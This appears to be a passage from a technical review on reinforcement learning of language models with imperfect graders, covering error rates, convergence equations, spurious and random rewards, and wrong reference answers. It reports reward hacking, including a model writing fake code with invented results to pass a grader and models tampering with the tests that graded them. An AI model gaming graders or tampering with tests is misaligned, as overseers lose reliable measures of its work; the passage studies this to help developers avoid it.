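| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change every time. Rad and colleagues also predict that any grader with a positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but they stopped training after 1,410 steps, when the accuracies still differed.

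The results for the two graders with a J of 0.3 complicate the theory. Rad and colleagues say their convergence formulas support the finding that false positives do more harm, but those formulas predict better results with the grader that passes every right answer. The formulas describe the end of training, though, and these models were still wrong more than 80% of the time. At that stage σ is 0.19 for the grader that passes no wrong answers and 0.44 for the other, so the main equation predicts that the model learns about twice as fast with the lower-σ grader, which is roughly what happened.

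The same calculation rates the grader with a J of 0.7 as equal to the better of these two, but that grader produced nearly twice the gain. The small group size is a likely reason. At the model's initial accuracy, a grader that passes 30% of right answers and no wrong ones would fail all eight answers in a group about 73% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. J therefore predicts the direction of learning better than its speed.

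*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates from 5% to 50%, mostly with one run per setting. The best score on unit tests fell from 0.892 with both rates at 5% to 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%, where J is zero. These are each run's highest scores, so they would not show a later decline.

### Why the time grows as 1/J

A J of 0.1 would require a hundred times as much training under the inverse-square law for noisy labels, but only ten times as much under Rad and colleagues' equation. Their equation averages over infinitely many answers at every step, which removes random error from the push towards right answers. A push a tenth as strong therefore takes ten times as long.

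Real training grades only a limited number, G, of answers to each question, which adds a random change of about η/√G to each step. Over T steps, the consistent push adds up to about ηJT and the random changes to about η√(T/G). The push exceeds the random changes once the number of graded answers, T × G, exceeds about 1/J², which is the same inverse-square law. This threshold is 100 answers when J is 0.1 and 10,000 when J is 0.01.

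Training time grows as 1/J at a fixed step size, and the number of graded answers needed grows as 1/J² at a fixed level of reliability. Both laws can hold in the same training run. Convergence takes about 1/(ηJ) steps, by which time the random changes have added up to about √(η/(JG)), where η is the step size and G is the group size. If J halves, a developer has to halve the step size or double the group size to keep this error the same. Either way, training needs four times as many graded answers.

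The inverse-square relationship is more direct with human preference labels, because the dataset is fixed in advance. In preference optimisation, a person picks the better of two answers and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find that when a share ε of these choices is reversed, the number of pairs needed grows at least as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms. Here γ measures how tightly each kind of example clusters in the model's internal activity.

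In their experiments on inclinations in Llama models, accuracy stayed high with more noise for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate) than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The models' internal activity also separated examples from counterexamples more clearly for willingness to trade. For both inclinations, an instruction-tuned model separated them better than its base model did and tolerated more noise. A model may therefore learn an inclination from noisier data if it already represents that inclination distinctly.

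### When the grader favours an unwanted behaviour

The same equation applies to any behaviour that some answers show and others don't. Let u be the share of answers that show it, and D the pass rate of those answers minus the pass rate of all others. Then

du/dt = η · (D/σ) · u²(1 − u)².

The behaviour spreads if the grader passes answers that show it more often than answers that don't, whether or not the answers are right. Pass rates of 62% and 60% are enough. Many developers penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, such a penalty stops the change at an intermediate level, so a slightly favoured behaviour would become more common without appearing in nearly every answer.

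A grader with a positive J can still ruin a model if it rewards a harmful behaviour. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a grader that passed every right answer and any wrong answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", a model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a perfect grader.

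This grader never rejected a right answer, so J could not fall below zero, and a theory that classes answers only as right or wrong predicts that learning would at worst stop. But an answer with "python" always passed, while other answers passed only when they were right, about 20% of the time at the start, so D was about 0.8. D was similar when the word was "Certainly", but a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. With that word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

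The grader's initial error rate did not predict the damage. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting only those on one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results. False negatives were much less harmful. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

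These errors were artificial, but real graders make similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model grader that wrongly accepted stock openings as correct, after which 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Models don't exploit every consistent error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the mistakes of an existing set of programming tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these mistakes raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. Incorrect answers that passed the tests also did not become more common over 800 steps. An incomplete test helps the model only on that test's problem, so there may have been no general trick to learn.

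### The behaviour has to appear first

If u is zero, the equation gives no growth, because the grader can't reward an answer that the model never writes. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, but a rare behaviour may still never appear during training. Rad and colleagues' runs produced about 164,000 answers. Among that many answers, a behaviour with a frequency of one in 10,000 would appear about 16 times, while one with a frequency of one in a million would have about a 15% chance of appearing at all.

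A low starting frequency slows growth by an uncertain amount. Under the equation, with the pass rates of 62% and 60% above, a behaviour that starts at 0.01% takes about 90 times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts at 1%. Rad and colleagues also derive a version for training that limits how much each step changes the model's probabilities. This version replaces u²(1 − u)² with u(1 − u), and the rarer behaviour then takes only twice as long.

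Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token sequences as triggers. Rare sequences usually faded if they tended to accompany wrong answers, but could spread as the model improved if they accompanied right ones. An unwanted behaviour might spread in the same way before the grader's errors favour it directly. A grader that rewards partial versions of a behaviour could also train a model, step by step, to produce something it would never have written at the start.

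Earlier training can supply the first examples too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could tamper with the tests that graded them. Six models first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without this earlier training, two of eight models learned to tamper, and their real performance levelled off. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a few examples missed by a data filter could matter more if reinforcement learning follows. Those examples would only have to make a behaviour common enough to occur during reinforcement learning, where a faulty grader could reward it.

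The same requirement limits the learning of new skills more than it limits changes in inclination. If a model can't write a working laboratory protocol, a grader that rewards only working protocols gives it no signal to learn from.

### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer makes J negative on that question, because correct answers fail and a wrong answer that matches the reference passes. A model can still improve on such questions by learning from other questions. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half of the reference answers wrong. Early in training, the model's most frequent answer became correct more often on both the correctly and the wrongly labelled questions. Its accuracy on the wrongly labelled questions fell behind only later.

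The wrong answers hurt the model's performance even when it could not produce them itself. When 10% of 800 problems were labelled with such answers, the model averaged 44.5% on maths tests, and when 50% were, it averaged 36.1%. Yang and colleagues replaced suspect labels with the model's most frequent answer if it had been the most frequent for some time and was becoming more so. This raised the average with 50% wrong labels to 44.9%.

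Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths test when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed only 30%. In theory, the average J of 0.4 in that run should only have slowed learning, so tolerance for grading errors also depends on the model.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for matching wrong answers. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for matching correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the answers labeled wrong and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed those, the trained model's accuracy was 9 points lower than with clean data, and no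 better than when the model was rewarded just for putting its answer in the required format.

Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers as reference answers, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Most of these labels should have been inactive. Perhaps the model's only signal came from a few rewards, most of them for wrong answers that matched the labels by accident.

### Rewards that carry no information

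Shao and colleagues also rewarded answers by coin flip. This makes J exactly zero, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. The same rewards usually did not help Llama and OLMo models.

Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already had a habit of writing Python code. It did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and it was about twice as accurate when it did. Random rewards raised this share to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points.

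Random rewards should strengthen this habit as often as they weaken it. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the 2026 revision they attribute the rise to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can grow in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, whereas one at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already does often. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

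Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They calculate that the direct training signal from clipping is too weak to teach a model anything useful, and find that clipping mainly makes the model more confident, which doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in some Llama and QwQ models.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations, only correct rewards improved it steadily. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

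These explanations are partly compatible, since both a coding habit and a memorised answer exist before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random rewards can improve a model only if it can already produce useful behaviour from the prompt. In one test, an OLMo model trained on random tokens reached very different accuracy depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

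The Python habit suggests that D = 0 is not a strict threshold for unwanted inclinations. A grader that neither favors nor penalizes an inclination could still make it more common. If clipping is the cause, this effect should occur mainly for inclinations the model already shows often and be small for rare ones.
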